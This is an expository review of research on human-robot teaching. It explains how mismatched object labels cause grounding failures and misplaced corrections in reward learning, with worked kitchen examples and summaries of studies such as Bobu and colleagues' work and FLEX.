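They applied the method to 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One person had written descriptions of the targets but could see only nearby things, while the other had binoculars and had to find and photograph the targets. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. A language model detected 1,447 discrepancies, with 44 to 176 per pair. Most were omissions, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

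Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also tested whether early discrepancies could predict later ones. For each pair, they averaged the number of discrepancies in the first three levels and used that average to predict the number in the fourth. The correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.56. As they acknowledge, this may mean only that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. The correlation doesn't show that a discrepancy in one level causes trouble in the next.

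The evidence linking discrepancies to performance is even weaker because it compares only two pairs, too few to establish a general relationship. One pair scored 8 out of 19 for finding targets. The other scored 5, had more discrepancies, and at one point was unsure whether both members were looking at the same water tower. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report that the language model updates the lists as well as human annotators do, but the evidence comes from separate work that was still under review. All the teams were human, so the method's performance with a robot teammate is unknown.

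A program that checks labels by comparing statements may miss confusion like that over the water tower. If each person says "I can see the water tower", the program may record agreement even though they are looking at different towers. It would need to track which tower each person means, as Li and colleagues did for the meadows.

### Reconciling two models

Once someone has found a discrepancy, at least one party has to change its mind. Many earlier methods assumed that either the person or the robot was right and corrected the other. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, instead let either party supply what the other is missing. Their procedure has five steps:

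1. The person and the robot each start with their own set of facts, make a plan and begin to carry it out.
2. A discussion starts if the person interrupts, or if the person does something the robot didn't predict. In the second case, the robot describes what it expected and what happened, and asks for an explanation.
3. A language model reads what the person says and decides who is missing a fact and what that fact is.
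4. If the robot is missing the fact, another language model updates the robot's planning model, and the robot explains the change. If the person is missing it, the robot tells them.
5. The robot asks the person to restate what it has said.

The aim is for each to predict the other's behaviour. Let r be the way the robot will actually act and r′ the way the person expects it to act. Let p and p′ be the same for the person's actions and the robot's expectations, and let d measure the difference between two ways of acting. Reconciliation is complete when

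d(r′, r) < ε and d(p′, p) < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The person and the robot therefore need to know only enough to anticipate each other.

Moorman and colleagues describe an implementation but report no results. They propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, each starting with facts that are correct but incomplete. The researchers would count how many facts they had to change to make the two sets match.

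That count could miss a mismatched label. Suppose the owner and the robot both have the fact "the soup needs salt", but the robot mixes up the salt and sugar jars. Their facts match word for word, so the count is zero. The owner may still interrupt when the robot picks up the sugar, and the discussion could then add a useful fact, such as "the salt is in the jar with the dent". The procedure can help here because the owner sees what the robot does, while the count is based only on their facts.

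### When to ask

Asking about every object would be tiresome. A study by Dillenbourg and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues cite, found that people's efforts to establish common ground depend on how likely it is that the other person lacks the information, what it costs to share it and what it costs not to. A robot can use the same considerations. If p is the probability that it has the wrong object, a question that would reliably catch the error is worth asking when

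p × cost of the error > cost of the question.

Suppose a question takes five seconds and fetching the wrong mug wastes a minute. The robot should ask if p is above about 8%. If the MapTask rates applied to the kitchen, it would ask about an object with a duplicate that only one party can see (12.0%), but not about one that both can see (0.2%). If the robot is about to throw the mug away, an error is much worse, so it should ask even when p is much lower.

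It is hard to estimate p, because the follower with one vast meadow on the map would have put it close to zero. A robot therefore shouldn't rely only on its own confidence to decide when to ask. It should also ask when it knows that it hasn't seen part of the kitchen, when two names sound similar or when someone may have moved things. The owner can help too, since whoever can see two things that fit a name is in the best position to point this out. In the meadow conversation, that was the giver.

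### What to say instead of "okay"

"Okay" can mean that the listener has heard the words, understood them, found the object or finished the task. Directors in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study sometimes checked again because they couldn't tell whether a matcher's "okay" meant "I understand you so far" or "I have placed the figure". *Grounding* (Kruijff-Korbayová, 2008) ranks acknowledgements above a relevant next contribution as evidence of understanding, in an ordering that goes back to Clark and Schaefer. That order seems wrong for a robot, because its "okay" may be automatic, while its next action can show which mug it has chosen.

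A small calculation shows how little an automatic "okay" is worth. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the robot has the right mug in mind, and it says "okay" 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Hearing "okay" raises the chance that it is right only to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 81%.

Suppose the robot has to say where the mug is, and it gives the location the owner expects 95% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. A matching answer then raises the chance that it is right to about 97%.

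Repeating the label doesn't help much either. Clark and Brennan note that callers to directory enquiries often repeat a telephone number to check that they have heard it correctly. This works for a number because only the digits matter. Repeating an object's label confirms the word but not which object it refers to, as when the giver and the follower both said "a vast meadow".

Clark and Brennan describe better checks for objects. The listener can offer a second description, as when one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park and the other asks if that is Joe Wright. If the object is in view, the listener can point and ask, "You mean this one?" A speaker giving a long instruction can also name the first object and wait for confirmation before saying what to do with it. This lets the owner correct the robot before it acts on the wrong thing.

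The second description should come from the listener. If the owner says "the blue mug, the one by the kettle" and the robot answers "okay", the owner has given more information but has no better evidence that the robot means the same mug. The description also has to distinguish between the likely candidates. If both mugs are blue and only one is by the kettle, the robot should ask "the one by the kettle?" rather than "the blue one?" The owner and the robot may also interpret spatial words differently, so pointing is safer than saying "the one on the left" when they face different ways.

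A location is useful for checking which object someone means, but it makes a poor permanent name because the object may move. In the tangram experiment, 90% of the references relied only on lasting properties such as shape, and 2% relied only on temporary facts such as where a figure had been in the previous round. Once the robot and its owner have agreed that they mean the mug by the kettle, they could call it "the chipped mug" from then on, because it will still be chipped after someone puts it away.

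## How mismatched labels misdirect human feedback

Owners also teach a robot by reacting to what it does, with a "good", a "no" or a hand on its arm. Such a reaction may contain no label for the robot to check, but the robot still has to work out what the owner was reacting to, and it can choose only among the things it represents. If it chooses the wrong one, the feedback is misplaced. A mismatched label makes this more likely, because a robot that doesn't count a handleless mug as a mug won't connect a reaction to that mug with mugs in general.

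### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose a handleless mug of coffee is on the kitchen table, and the owner wants the robot's arm to keep clear of it. The owner could teach this in four ways, and the robot could misinterpret each one.

| Feedback | What the owner does | What the robot may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or blame | Says "bad" when the arm knocks the mug, which is on a red tray | Avoid red trays |
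| Spoken correction | Says "keep away from the mug" | Avoid the measuring jug, the only thing on the table it calls a mug |
| Physical correction | Pushes the arm around the mug | Avoid the laptop, because the push also moved the arm away from it |
| Demonstration | Guides the arm by hand along a path that avoids the mug | Prefer the side of the table near the window |

Praise and blame carry the least information, because they often give a single verdict on a whole series of movements. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stocks shelves. It keeps failing at red shelves, but the cause is floor vibration near a conveyor belt. The colour and the vibration fit the failures equally well, so a robot that learns only from outcomes adopts the rule "avoid red shelves". The CoinRun agents went wrong in a similar way, because their reward fitted both "go right" and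 "get the coin".

A person can also choose the better of two movements, but the movements usually differ in several respects, so the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) proposes that people add a short reason to each choice, and reports that this significantly reduced the tendency to credit features that merely accompanied the preferred movement. But a reason helps only if the person and the robot mean the same things by its labels. "This one, because it kept away from the mug" would lead the kitchen robot to credit the movement's distance from the measuring jug.

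Spoken corrections have the same weakness. Naming an object narrows down what the owner might have meant, but it can exclude the right object if the robot attaches the name to a different one. Suppose the mug and the jug are both on the table, and the owner means the mug but the robot takes the name to mean the jug. The robot will avoid the jug and may pass closer to the mug. Nothing prompts it to revise its interpretation unless the owner objects again or the correction can edit the robot's features.

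A push or a demonstration contains no words, so the robot has to explain the movement using its list of features.

### A push around a mug

The robot is carrying a plate across the table. The handleless mug is in its way, with the laptop just beyond, and the owner pushes the arm around the mug. The robot scores each path by three features:

reward = w₁ · laptop distance + w₂ · height + w₃ · mug clearance.

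All three weights start at zero. Mug clearance is the distance to the nearest object that the robot counts as a mug, up to a maximum of 1. The robot doesn't count the handleless one and there are no others on the table, so this feature is 1 before and after the push. The push also happens to raise laptop distance by 0.3 and height by 0.1. A simple learning rule is

new weights = old weights + change in features.

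| Feature | Change caused by the push | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Height | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mug clearance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot has learned to avoid the laptop and, to a lesser extent, to keep its arm high. It has learned nothing about mugs.

The next day, the laptop is on the other side of the mug. The owner again pushes the arm around the mug, which now brings it 0.4 closer to the laptop. The laptop weight becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so after two consistent corrections the robot slightly prefers to be near the laptop. If the robot had counted the handleless mug as a mug, and each push had raised mug clearance by 0.5, the two intended changes would have added up to a mug weight of 1.0. The accidental changes to the laptop weight would still have largely cancelled out, leaving it at −0.1, but it would have mattered much less.

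A mismatched label can even make the robot learn the opposite of what the person meant. Suppose the measuring jug had been on the table during the first push, and going around the mug had brought the arm 0.2 closer to the jug. The weight for mug clearance would then have fallen to −0.2, and the robot would have learned to move closer to mugs.

One remedy is to update only the feature that changed most. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced unintended learning. In the kitchen, it would leave the height weight at zero, but the robot would still attribute the correction to the laptop. In the paper's own method, the person moves an object while the robot's path stays the same. If the owner slides the mug aside, the distance between the arm and the laptop doesn't change, so the robot can't attribute the correction to the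 laptop. The robot still needs some way to represent the object that moved.

### Estimating whether a correction makes sense

A robot can also check whether any of its features explains a push well. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it detects that the push has changed the arm's distance from the table. A standard method would therefore teach it to carry cups closer to the table. But a hard sideways push is an inefficient way to lower an arm, which suggests that she wanted something else.

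Their model assumes that a person balances the result of a push against the effort. The probability of a push u is proportional to

exp(−β · [θ · Φ + λ‖u‖²]).

Here Φ lists the features of the path after the push, θ lists their weights, ‖u‖² measures effort, and the constant λ sets how much effort matters. The bracketed expression is a cost to be minimized, so the learning rule subtracts the change in features instead of adding it. β measures how reliably the person's input follows from the robot's features. At β = 0 the pushes look random, and at very large β they look almost perfectly efficient.

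Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push by comparing u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. In practice they calculate β separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident.

For an arm with seven joints, k = 7. Suppose λ = 1 and the owner's push around the mug has a squared size of 9, but a push of squared size 4 would have raised laptop distance by the same 0.3. Then β = 7 / (2 × 5) = 0.7. If the owner had been thinking of the laptop and pushed almost directly away from it, with a squared size of 4.2, β would have been 7 / (2 × 0.2) = 17.5.

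These numbers have no absolute meaning, so the robot needs examples of high and low values. The researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature of an arm's movement, such as its distance from the table or the angle of the cup it was holding. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about that feature and if it hadn't. The estimates were close to zero without the right feature and significantly higher with it. From this data the robot can estimate the probability p that a new push makes sense in terms of its own features. The learning rule for rewards then becomes, roughly,

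new weights = old weights + p · change in features.

If p is 0.1, the push around the mug gives the laptop a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.3. The robot still learns nothing about mugs, but its error about the laptop is smaller.

Another 12 people tested the method on a real arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that the participants had to correct. In those tasks, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the intended one than using a fixed β did. When the robot had the right feature, the methods didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because discounting a correction doesn't supply the missing feature.

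A low β is most useful as a reason to ask a question. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that when every explanation of the input looks unreliable, a robot could stop for clarification or ignore the input and carry on. Ignoring it would be wrong in the kitchen, because the mug would still be in the arm's way.

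### A wrong feature that happens to fit

The 2020 paper extends the method to demonstrations. The robot considered three features: how efficient the movement was, how close the cup stayed to the table and how far from a laptop. It assigned a probability to every combination of 19 weightings and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people then guided the arm by hand, with different aims.

| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
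|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weighting with high reliability, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keeping the cup away from their own body | No | Low reliability for every weighting |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high reliability, from some demonstrations |
| Keeping the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weighting from all 12 |

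The third case is the most serious failure. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot couldn't represent a preference for avoiding the body, but its laptop feature could explain these paths, so it gave them a high estimated reliability (β). Other people took a short path around their body that went near the laptop, and their demonstrations received a low β. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, though it still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

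The same thing could happen with the push in the kitchen. If the mug is directly in front of the laptop, the natural push around the mug may also be the gentlest way to move the arm away from the laptop. Then u and u* are almost equal, so β is high and the robot makes the wrong update at nearly full strength. Moving the laptop before the next correction creates a contrast scene, in which avoiding the mug and avoiding the laptop require different movements.

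The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best-scoring movement was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked poor even though the robot had the right feature. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing or that the robot has a bad model of how people demonstrate, and Bobu and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two.

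Adding many more features doesn't solve the problem, because a larger set is more likely to include an irrelevant feature that fits the person's feedback. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues define a measure of how well a robot's representation matches a person's that accounts for this. The measure improves when a linear combination of the robot's features can reproduce the person's across all situations, and worsens with each feature the robot adds. Laptop distance is a fair substitute for mug distance when the mug is in front of the laptop, but not across all the ways the owner might arrange the table.

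### What the demonstrator understood

A robot can have all the right features and still misread a demonstration if the person planned with a simplified version of the situation, called a construal. Rane and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example of a pedestrian who didn't recognise a bike lane.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers only the reward R behind an observed path ζ. Rane and colleagues infer the reward jointly with T̃, the person's beliefs about what each action will do:

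P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

For each pair of a reward R and a construal T̃, the observer calculates how likely someone who wanted R and planned according to T̃ would be to take the path.

The tests used simulated mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks as obstacles. Some blocks have lighter notches that a person can walk through, but not everyone notices them. In the hardest scenario, the person prefers pink and ignores the notches, but can reach the pink goal without them in only one of the three mazes.

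| Possible explanation | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink and uses notches | Pink | Pink | Pink |
| Prefers yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Prefers pink and ignores notches | Pink | Yellow | Yellow |
| Observed | Pink | Yellow | Yellow |

An observer that assumes everyone uses the notches can consider only the first two explanations. Yellow fits two mazes and pink fits one, and the standard method inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred pink. In the three easier scenarios, the methods performed about equally well.

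Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker preferred pink and had realised the notches were passable. In the easier scenarios, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal, and in the hard one 70% did, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that most people can take another person's construal into account, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted, because the instructions explained that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to notches.

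People's judgements correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. With four points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the joint method's correlation does, but that doesn't show that the two correlations differ. The hard scenario alone is more persuasive than the correlations, since it is the one where the standard method failed and most people succeeded.

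The paper also gives a mathematical limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

performance gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · mismatch.

The discount γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and R_max is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the true probabilities of an action's outcomes and the probabilities the person assumes, taken for the action where that sum is largest. It ranges from 0 to 2.

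Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the mismatch is 0.2. The limit is then 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.2 = 18. Total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20, and the limit is useless once the mismatch is above about 0.22. Someone who mistakes a notch for a solid wall has a mismatch of 2, which gives a limit of 180. The formula shows that the potential loss grows with the mismatch, but the evidence that large losses occur comes from the mazes.

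Joint inference could in principle cover labels too. A robot watching its owner put the mugs away could infer both what the owner wants and what the owner counts as a mug. But each of the 20 kitchen objects may or may not be a mug, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of objects that "mug" could refer to. The robot would need a short list of plausible definitions, such as "has a handle" and "people drink from it". Rane and colleagues likewise built the two possible construals into their program, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't be enough in real settings.

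### Neglected or unimportant

People also demonstrate parts of a task carelessly even when they understand it. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a full cup may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and ignore how close it passes to the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such lapses by examining how demonstrations vary. If the cup's angle is nearly the same every time but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the person was probably controlling the angle but not the distance.

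The robot can't compare those variations directly, because degrees and centimetres are different units and some features naturally vary more than others. For each feature, Merker and colleagues therefore simulate some demonstrators who control it and others who ignore it. The robot compares the variation in the real demonstrations with the simulated variation and selects the set of neglected features that best explains what it observed. A language model first removes features that most people wouldn't consider relevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork.

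High variation still has two possible causes. In Merker and colleagues' model, the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …),

where φᵢ is the value of a feature, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how carefully they demonstrated it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. This is zero if the person cares about the laptop but neglected it, and also if they were careful but don't mind where the laptop is. More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate neglect from indifference, so the robot has to ask.

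In this method, the robot says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It then uses the new demonstrations to learn about that feature and the original ones to learn about the rest.

In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave demonstrations after three kinds of request. The researchers measured how the extra demonstrations changed the quality of the movements the robot selected using its learned reward. A change of 1 would equal the full range from the worst available movement to the best.

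| Request | Average change |
|---|---|
| The robot named the feature | +0.021 |
| The robot first showed how it would currently move | −0.016 |
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the gain is only about 2% of the range. The researchers chose the feature that the robot named, so it was always the right one. The study therefore tested the value of a correct question, not the robot's ability to find one. In simulations that tested the detection step, the full method generally did better than asking about random features.

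Much of the benefit came from how the robot used the answers. When it gave all the demonstrations equal weight, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, about the same as the alternatives. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. After watching the robot move, people often picked the wrong feature to correct. Naming the feature did affect what they tried to do, since nearly all reported emphasising it, but the name may have helped mainly by showing the robot what the new demonstrations were about.

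The feature's name was also ambiguous. Told that the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. The standard deviation of that feature rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. An instruction such as "Stay at least 30 centimetres from the laptop" would be easier to demonstrate consistently.

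Asking for demonstrations also may not show whether an owner has neglected a feature or doesn't care about it. An owner who doesn't care about the laptop might still avoid it carefully when asked to focus on it, and the robot would learn a preference that the owner doesn't have. The study couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers had told participants that all the features mattered. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether a feature matters, which would take the owner a few seconds. Even then, the robot can ask only about features it already represents, so it would never ask about keeping clear of a mug that it doesn't recognize as a mug.

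### Teachers who misread the agent

People choose feedback based on how they think the agent learns, which they often misjudge. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle like sudoku, using tokens with different colours, shapes and sizes. In each of 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and wrote down what they were trying to teach. The robot learned only from what the tokens had in common or how they all differed, and it never received the text.

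One illustration in the paper is a teacher who wants the robot to recognise large tokens but shows it three small ones, so it learns "small". Feedback based only on performance would be positive, because the robot has learned something. Richter and colleagues instead calculate a mismatch score for each round:

mismatch = 1 − (intended concepts learned / all concepts learned).

The score is 1 in this case, and also when the robot learns nothing. The formula misses some failures, though. If a teacher intends to teach shapes and colours but the robot learns only colours, it gives 0, a perfect score. Richter and colleagues give 0.5 for that case, which would require dividing by the number of concepts the teacher intended.

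| Feedback to the teacher | Concepts taught | Agreement with "I have a correct mental model" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the teacher's intention | 80.9% | 2.06 |
| Based only on whether the robot learned | 73.4% | 2.24 |
| None | 68.3% | 2.28 |

Comparing intentions with results seems to have helped people teach, although its advantage over performance-based feedback only just passed a one-sided significance test. It didn't make them feel they understood the robot better. The method also relies on a language model to match the teacher's words to the robot's concepts. This matching is simple for "large" in a game with three sizes, but in a kitchen it would raise the same problem of shared labels.

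Teachers can also fail to recognise that an agent is learning. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, analysed 816 statements from *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), in which people described how they thought reinforcement learning agents were learning. Observers often took exploration for random behaviour, overlooked gradual progress or decided that an agent had the wrong priorities. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". An agent may be learning a lot while it still appears to fail, so a teacher who thinks it isn't learning may interrupt at the wrong time.

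Hilpert and colleagues propose that the agent display a signal called Insight, the average size of its prediction errors over the last few steps. In tests on a simulated cleaning robot, the signal rose when the robot made important discoveries and fell as its behaviour settled. They didn't test whether people understand the signal. It also shows only how much an agent is learning, not what, so a robot that had just drawn the wrong lesson from a large surprise could produce as strong a signal as one that had drawn the right one.

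People who sense that something is wrong may change how they give feedback. According to *Teaching is a Process* (2026), teachers whose natural approach doesn't suit the robot "hack" their own signals to compensate. An owner who notices that the arm avoids the laptop might put the laptop next to the mug. This protects the mug while the laptop stays there, but it also gives the robot more evidence for the wrong lesson.

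### Signs of misplaced feedback

An owner can notice several of these problems without seeing the robot's weights, although some checks are easier with a record of what it has learned.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has to repeat a correction after objects move | The robot credited a nearby object or a position | Repeat the correction with the objects in different places |
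| A correction spoils something that was already right | The correction changed other features by accident | Undo it, then change one thing at a time |
| A weight rises after one correction and falls after the next | The robot lacks the feature the owner cares about | Ask the robot what it is trying to avoid |
| A push is much harder than the recorded lesson required | The owner meant something else | Have the robot ask before it learns from the push |
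| Demonstrations vary widely in one respect | The owner neglected it or doesn't care about it | Ask whether it matters before giving more demonstrations |
| The robot reports a lesson the owner didn't intend | The two link the feedback to different things | Compare their labels for the objects involved |
| The owner relies on tricks to get the right behaviour | The robot has learned from something that accompanies the real reason | Remove the trick and test again |

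These signs may all be absent if a wrong feature has fitted every scene so far. The owner can test for this by taking the laptop out of the room, leaving the mug where it is and asking the robot to carry a plate across the table. If the arm heads straight for the mug, the earlier corrections probably taught it about the laptop rather than the mug.

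## Correcting the labels and checking them again after changes

If the arm heads straight for the mug, more pushes of the same kind won't help, because the robot still can't connect those pushes with that mug. The owner has to correct the label or the features behind it, and the right correction depends on how the two semantic maps differ.

### Matching the repair to the mismatch

| Mismatch | Repair | In the kitchen |
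|---|---|---|
| Missing | Teach the label, and a new feature if the robot has none that fits | Show the robot the trivet and name it |
| Merged | Split the category by teaching a feature that separates its members | Point out that the ladle is deeper than the serving spoon |
| Split | Merge the categories by teaching that the difference doesn't matter | Say that folded and hanging tea towels are the same kind of thing |
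| Swapped | Exchange the words and leave the categories alone | Rename the salt and sugar jars |
| Too narrow | Widen the label with things the robot wrongly leaves out | Show it the two mugs without handles |
| Too wide | Narrow the label with things the robot wrongly includes | Show it the jug and say "not a mug" |
| Wrong instance | Tie the label to a lasting property of the right object | Say "my mug is the chipped one" |

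The robot may also use a feature that has nothing to do with the task, such as distance from the laptop when the owner cares only about the mug. In that case, the owner should remove the feature.

Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, distinguish a robot that lacks a feature from one that has learned the feature badly. Both faults can produce the same behaviour. A robot that ignores a handleless mug may have no feature for what people drink from and need a new one, or it may have learned that feature from too few examples and need more. Bobu and Peng treat telling these cases apart as an open problem.

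Correcting a label also doesn't undo what the robot has already learned using it. If the robot kept a record of the owner's pushes around the mug, it could reinterpret them with the corrected label. Otherwise the owner has to teach the lesson again.

### Editing features with a sentence

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system that edits a robot's features in response to corrections in ordinary language. The robot learns which features matter from language, and then learns how much each one matters from demonstrations.

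One test takes place in a simulated kitchen on a 9-by-9 grid. The robot starts with two features, its distance to the goal and its distance to the fridge. The user wants it to avoid hot appliances and says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." FLEX uses the language model GPT-4o to make three kinds of edit in a fixed order:

1. Add. The model judges whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes distance to the stove and writes code to compute it.
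2. Generalize. The model works out the intent behind the correction and checks each feature against it. It replaces distance to the stove with distance to any heat source, which also covers the kettle.
3. Mask. The model considers each feature in turn and removes any that the task doesn't need, here the distance to the fridge.

Adding features comes first because a new feature may need widening, and masking comes last so that the model evaluates the features in their final form. The robot then relearns its weights from demonstrations.

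The researchers built seven scenarios, one for each combination of edits. They compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that starts with a long list of features and only removes them, and one that prompts GPT-4o once for a complete new list. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as possible, and 0 means it took the worst path.

| Edits needed | FLEX | Adding only | Removing only | Single request |
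|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalize and mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The scenarios favour FLEX over the methods limited to one kind of edit, since most of them require an edit those methods can't make. The comparison with the single-request method is fairer because it could make any edit. The single-request method's scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, which suggests that taking the edits one at a time makes the language model more reliable.

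The edits still sometimes fail. In 105 trials of each, adding failed in 8.6%, generalizing in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include a wrong edit, and five corrections would have a 61% chance of including at least one wrong edit. Not every wrong edit changes what the robot does, and a later correction may fix the error, but an owner can't assume a correction changed only what it was meant to change.

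### Five corrections in a row

The researchers also tested series of corrections on a simulated robot arm, changing the objects on the table between them. In one series, the arm carries a full cup of coffee, and the user wants it to avoid all electronic devices.

| Stage | On the table | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Adds closeness to the bowl |
| 2 | The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Adds distance from the laptop |
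| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Removes the bowl feature |
| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Widens "laptop" to electronic devices |

The user's first correction is a mistake, because the bowl doesn't matter. This mistake does no harm until stage 3, when the bowl feature draws the arm towards the laptop. In stage 4, the arm avoids the phone only because the laptop is in the same place. The robot has no feature for phones, but the user sees the right movement and approves it. Removing the laptop creates a contrast scene that exposes the mismatch.

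After each correction, the researchers tested the new set of features on all five stages, including the earlier ones. FLEX scored well after one or two corrections and kept doing so. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections in five stages with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding-only method for completing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour intact. They rated it significantly higher than the removing-only method only for understanding their intent. Differences in ease of use weren't significant. The study didn't include the single-request method, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the benefit of separate steps.

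Participants watched a simulation because some of the methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers chose the preference that participants corrected the robot towards, and showed them the intended movement. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, although nobody corrected a real robot as it moved. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the series.

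FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely held preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but not for unusual ones. It also uses the words of a correction only to choose features, even when they indicate how much a feature matters. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" calls for a larger weight.

A more serious limitation for shared labels is that the language model received a written list of each scene's objects and their properties, with the phone already marked "electronic". If the kitchen robot's list called the measuring jug a mug, FLEX would use the wrong label. It can correct judgements about which objects matter to a task, but it depends on other methods to identify those objects.

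### Repairs that need fewer words

When a push doesn't fit any of the robot's features, the owner can teach the missing feature by moving the robot's arm. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, call each lesson a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, the owner starts with the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

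The robot assumes that the feature's value, φ, falls along the trace. For an earlier position s and a later one s′, it models the probability that s has the higher value as

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

The robot then trains a small neural network to make these probabilities high for every such pair. A trace of 39 positions contains 741 pairs, so ten traces provide 7,410. The robot also learns from another 90 pairs that the traces have similar starting values and similar ending values. Once it has the feature, it uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to update the weights.

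In a simulator, 12 people gave ten traces for each of three features. Rewards built on their features were more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's full demonstrations on a real arm. However, the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. An owner might not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort. The network also received the objects' positions as input, so a trace can't teach the robot to avoid a mug it hasn't located.

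Other owners may not be able to say which feature is missing. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, asked people to watch three robot movements and choose the two most alike. If A and B are the similar pair and C is the odd one out, training reduces

max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α),

where d is the distance between two movements in the robot's representation and α is a margin. The penalty disappears once A is closer to B than to C by at least α. The same rule applies with A and B exchanged.

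Ten people answered 100 of these questions each. The resulting representation was about twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the two features that mattered, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It worked almost as well for people whose answers were left out of its training, so owners could share the work of answering. Some participants found it hard to choose when the movements differed in both features, and some judged the same movements differently from another viewpoint. The questions could help a robot separate two categories it had merged, but because they don't name the features, they couldn't reveal that it had swapped the words for those categories.

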